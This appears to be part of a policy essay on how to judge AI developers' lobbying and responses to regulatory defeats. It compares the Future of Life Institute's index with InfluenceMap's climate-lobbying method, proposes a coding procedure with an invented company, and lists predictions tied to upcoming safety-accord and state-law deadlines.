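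This indicator has no score of its own. The institute's staff compile the evidence, and a panel of seven outside experts then grades whole areas of conduct, giving each indicator whatever weight they like. Lobbying is one of ten indicators in the area "Information Sharing and Public Messaging". Anthropic got a B+ in this area, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+ and xAI a D. Outsiders can't tell how much of Anthropic's grade comes from its support for the Illinois audit bill and how much from its publishing the standing instructions it gives its models.

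The evidence also has gaps. The institute lists OpenAI as having "no public stance" on California's SB 53, but its reviewers criticise the company for opposing the bill. It lists Meta the same way, although reporters named Meta among the bill's most vocal opponents. The entry for xAI leaves out the company's lawsuits against California and Colorado, both filed before June. The only evidence of Google's and Meta's positions on the Illinois bill is that their trade association, CCIA, opposed it.

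The reviewers' written comments are more useful than the grades because readers can check them against the record. For example, the reviewers contrast what Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, says about AI risk with Google's conduct in politics.

### How InfluenceMap scores climate lobbying

InfluenceMap is a think tank that tracks how companies lobby on climate policy. As of September 2024, it covered about 600 companies and 300 trade associations. Its *LobbyMap Methodology* explains how staff score each piece of evidence, such as a reply to a government consultation, from −2 for opposing a policy to +2 for strongly supporting it. They compare the company's position with the findings of the UN's climate science panel or with a government's own proposal, so they don't have to decide which policies are best.

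They use a government's proposal as a benchmark only if industry hasn't already reshaped it. Otherwise a company could weaken a bill and then earn full marks for supporting what was left. The same precaution would help with SB 53, which no longer required audits by the time Anthropic endorsed it. AI has no equivalent of the UN panel, so the best available benchmark may be a bill as its sponsor first introduced it. First drafts have mistakes too, so a scorer should also record what the company proposed instead.

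InfluenceMap gives the most weight to consultation replies and statements by senior managers, and it ignores evidence more than five years old. It measures how actively a company lobbies separately from which side it takes, and it gives no score for a company's own lobbying if there is too little evidence to judge it. Trade associations get their own scores. These affect a company's overall rating more if the company has a seat on the association's board, and less if it has publicly disagreed with the association.

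The method can't detect private lobbying, as InfluenceMap acknowledges. When it finds nothing in one type of source, it spreads that source's weight over the others. Suppose a company supports a carbon tax on its website, for +1, and opposes it in a consultation, for −2. If the consultation has three times the weight of the website, the average is (1 − 6)/4 = −1.25. If the company makes the same objection in a private meeting instead, only the website counts and it scores +1. (The weights are invented.)

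InfluenceMap also measures a company's position without considering what that position costs the company. A solar panel manufacturer could get a perfect score for supporting policies that increase its profits. This matters a great deal to anyone trying to work out whether a company is sincere, and less to investors who want to know which side it is on.

### A procedure for coding responses to a defeat

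The following procedure uses parts of all three methods and adds cost as a factor. One researcher could apply it to a single company and a single law in a few days, with a second person to check the coding.

1. Define the defeat in one sentence and date it. Use the day of the signature, ruling, demand or decisive vote, and choose it before looking at what the company did next.
2. Record what the company wanted, using its last statement before that date, and what it was already doing. If it made no statement, write "unknown" rather than "neutral".
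3. Log everything the company does about the rule for the next twelve months, searching the same sources for every company. Check for each of the six kinds of response, from compliance to national-security arguments, and note which ones never happened. If the rule starts later than that, add the first 90 days after it takes effect.
4. Code each response for whether it adds to or reduces the protection the rule was meant to provide, what it cost, what private benefit the company could expect, and whether the company could easily reverse it.
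5. Put trade associations' actions on a separate sheet, noting the company's role in the association and any public disagreement.
6. Have two people code the log independently, and report how often they agreed before they discuss it.
7. Write the strongest rival explanation next to each response, with something that would help to tell the two apart.

Cost and private benefit need the same scale so that the coders can compare them. One option is 0 for less than 0.01 percent of yearly revenue, 1 for up to 0.1 percent, 2 for up to 1 percent and 3 for anything more. Private benefit includes sales, reputation and avoided penalties, but not the value the company places on safety itself. The grades are coarse because outsiders can seldom estimate these amounts more precisely.

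A response counts in the company's favour if it adds protection, has a cost grade at least one above its private-benefit grade, and is hard to reverse. It counts against the company if it reduces protection, has a cost grade of at least 1, and goes further than the company's stated objection required. All other responses, probably the majority, stay in the log as unclear.

Raw agreement between coders can look better than it is, because two people guessing at random will often agree. In the White House study, the two coders agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 75.6 percent. If each had handed out points at random to 53.3 percent of the items, the study's average, they would still have agreed about 50.2 percent of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement the coders covered:

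(0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51.

They got about halfway, which is respectable for vaguely worded commitments but leaves a lot to judgement. Coders who must estimate private benefits may well do worse.

### An invented company

Larkfield is an invented AI developer with $5 billion in yearly revenue. On 1 March 2027, its home state enacts a law requiring yearly outside audits from January 2028. Larkfield has never commissioned an outside audit, and it has opposed the bill in its own name, arguing that published audit reports would reveal trade secrets. On the scale above, grade 1 starts at $500,000, grade 2 at $5 million and grade 3 at $50 million.

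| Response by 29 February 2028 | Effect on protection | Cost | Private benefit | Easy to reverse? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive praises "good audits" | None | 0 | 1 | Yes | Unclear |
| Commissions an audit nine months early and publishes it | Adds | 2 | 1 | No | For |
| Sues to strike down the whole law | Reduces | 1 | 2 | Yes | Against |
| Completes the compulsory audit on time | Adds | 2 | 3 | No | Unclear |

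The coders counted Larkfield's early audit in its favour because it cost $8 million and they estimated its private benefit at $3 million, mainly from being better prepared for the compulsory audit. They counted Larkfield's lawsuit against it because the company could have asked the court to keep only the sensitive parts of the reports secret. The overall result is therefore mixed. Larkfield's trade association also asked Congress to override the law, which the coders record on the separate sheet.

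Now suppose one coder learns that Larkfield was bidding for a hospital contract worth $40 million in profit, and that the early audit raised its chance of winning by 20 percentage points. This adds $8 million to the expected private benefit, bringing it to $11 million and moving it from grade 1 to grade 2. The audit no longer costs more than it brings in, so the coder marks it as unclear, and only the lawsuit still counts as a response.

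If the coders instead decided that no court order could have kept the secrets safe, they would code the lawsuit as unclear, only the audit would count, and the result would move the other way. The same four responses can therefore make Larkfield look good, bad or mixed, depending on two debatable estimates. The coders should publish every result that reasonable judgements would give and say which estimate each one depends on.

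### Small samples, hidden lobbying and interested raters

Few companies train frontier models, and each has suffered only a handful of defeats. Suppose three of a company's responses to four defeats count in its favour and one counts against it. If each result were a coin toss, the company would do at least that well about 31 percent of the time. The four responses also may not be independent. With so little data, publishing the individual results is better than ranking companies. Comparing several companies' responses to the same law also helps, since the companies all face the same wording and politics.

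Hidden lobbying is harder to deal with. Researchers can file records requests, as InfluenceMap does, but officials may refuse them, as California's did over SB 53. Researchers can then report a best-case and a worst-case score. If Larkfield's lobbyists held ten meetings with no public record of what was said, the worst case assumes that they tried to weaken the law in all of them. A wide gap between the two would show that the score depends mostly on what outsiders can't see. It would also give an honest company a reason to publish its lobbying papers.

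Raters have interests too. The Future of Life Institute grades how companies engage with policy while making its own policy recommendations to the US government. In the same area of its index, it credits companies for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement it promoted that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. One of the seven panellists founded Encode, the advocacy group whose lawyer OpenAI subpoenaed. The institute says it chose panellists without conflicts of interest, but it keeps their individual grades confidential, so nobody else can check whether any of them treated a company harshly. Publishing those grades would help. For a coded log, a critic and a defender of the company could each code the entries under rules they agreed beforehand, and readers could put more trust in the results they agree on.

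Companies may also learn to do things just to raise their scores. In December 2025 the institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Fortune (2025) that the industry had begun to take the index more seriously, citing Google's greater openness about its whistleblower policy. At the time, Meta was the only one of the five American companies that didn't answer the survey. In the next edition, Meta answered it and rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers also credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework, so the survey probably explains little of its rise. But a company that only wants a better grade will start with the easiest indicators, such as answering the survey.

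Random checks make this kind of performance riskier. Suppose a company claims to have met all 30 items on a list but has exaggerated six of them. An inspector who examines five items chosen at random has about a 70 percent chance of finding at least one exaggeration. The company can't prepare only for those five because it doesn't know which the inspector will choose. The inspector needs access to internal records, which a company could grant voluntarily or a law could require.

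### Predictions to make before the next deadlines

An interpretation of a company's motives is easier to trust if it predicts something the company hasn't done yet. Several deadlines are close, and the first come from a voluntary agreement with the Trump administration. In September, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) had agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight.

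The companies set dates for these commitments on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The last commitment is softer. The White House said only that each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by that date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

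Hiring an auditor by the end of December would be weak evidence of sincerity. It costs these companies very little, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, so a company that wanted to avoid regulation would also meet the first deadline. The choice of auditor and its access are more informative. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in mid-2026 that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Hiring an auditor that met the independence rules in Illinois's SB 315, a year before that law requires one, would therefore be a visible change.

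Observers can write down a probability for each event and later calculate its Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80 percent forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks a company is sincere and someone who thinks it is an imitator should choose events on which their forecasts differ. If both are 95 percent sure that the company will hire an auditor, they can't settle their disagreement by seeing whether it does.

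The table suggests a prediction for each date. The first compulsory audit reports in Illinois should appear in 2028.

| Date | What happens | Prediction to make about each company it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Accord deadline for the safety team, auditor and plan | It will have named its auditor and described the auditor's access |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act and parts of Illinois's SB 315 take effect | Its framework for New York will promise at least as much as its California one did in December 2026 |
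| 31 January 2027 | Accord deadline for minimum standards; target date for the board review | It will have published the standards and confirmed that the committee met |
| August 2027 | EU duties extend to models released before August 2025 | It will document its older models rather than withdraw them |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's audit requirement begins | It will already have published an audit that meets the Illinois rules |
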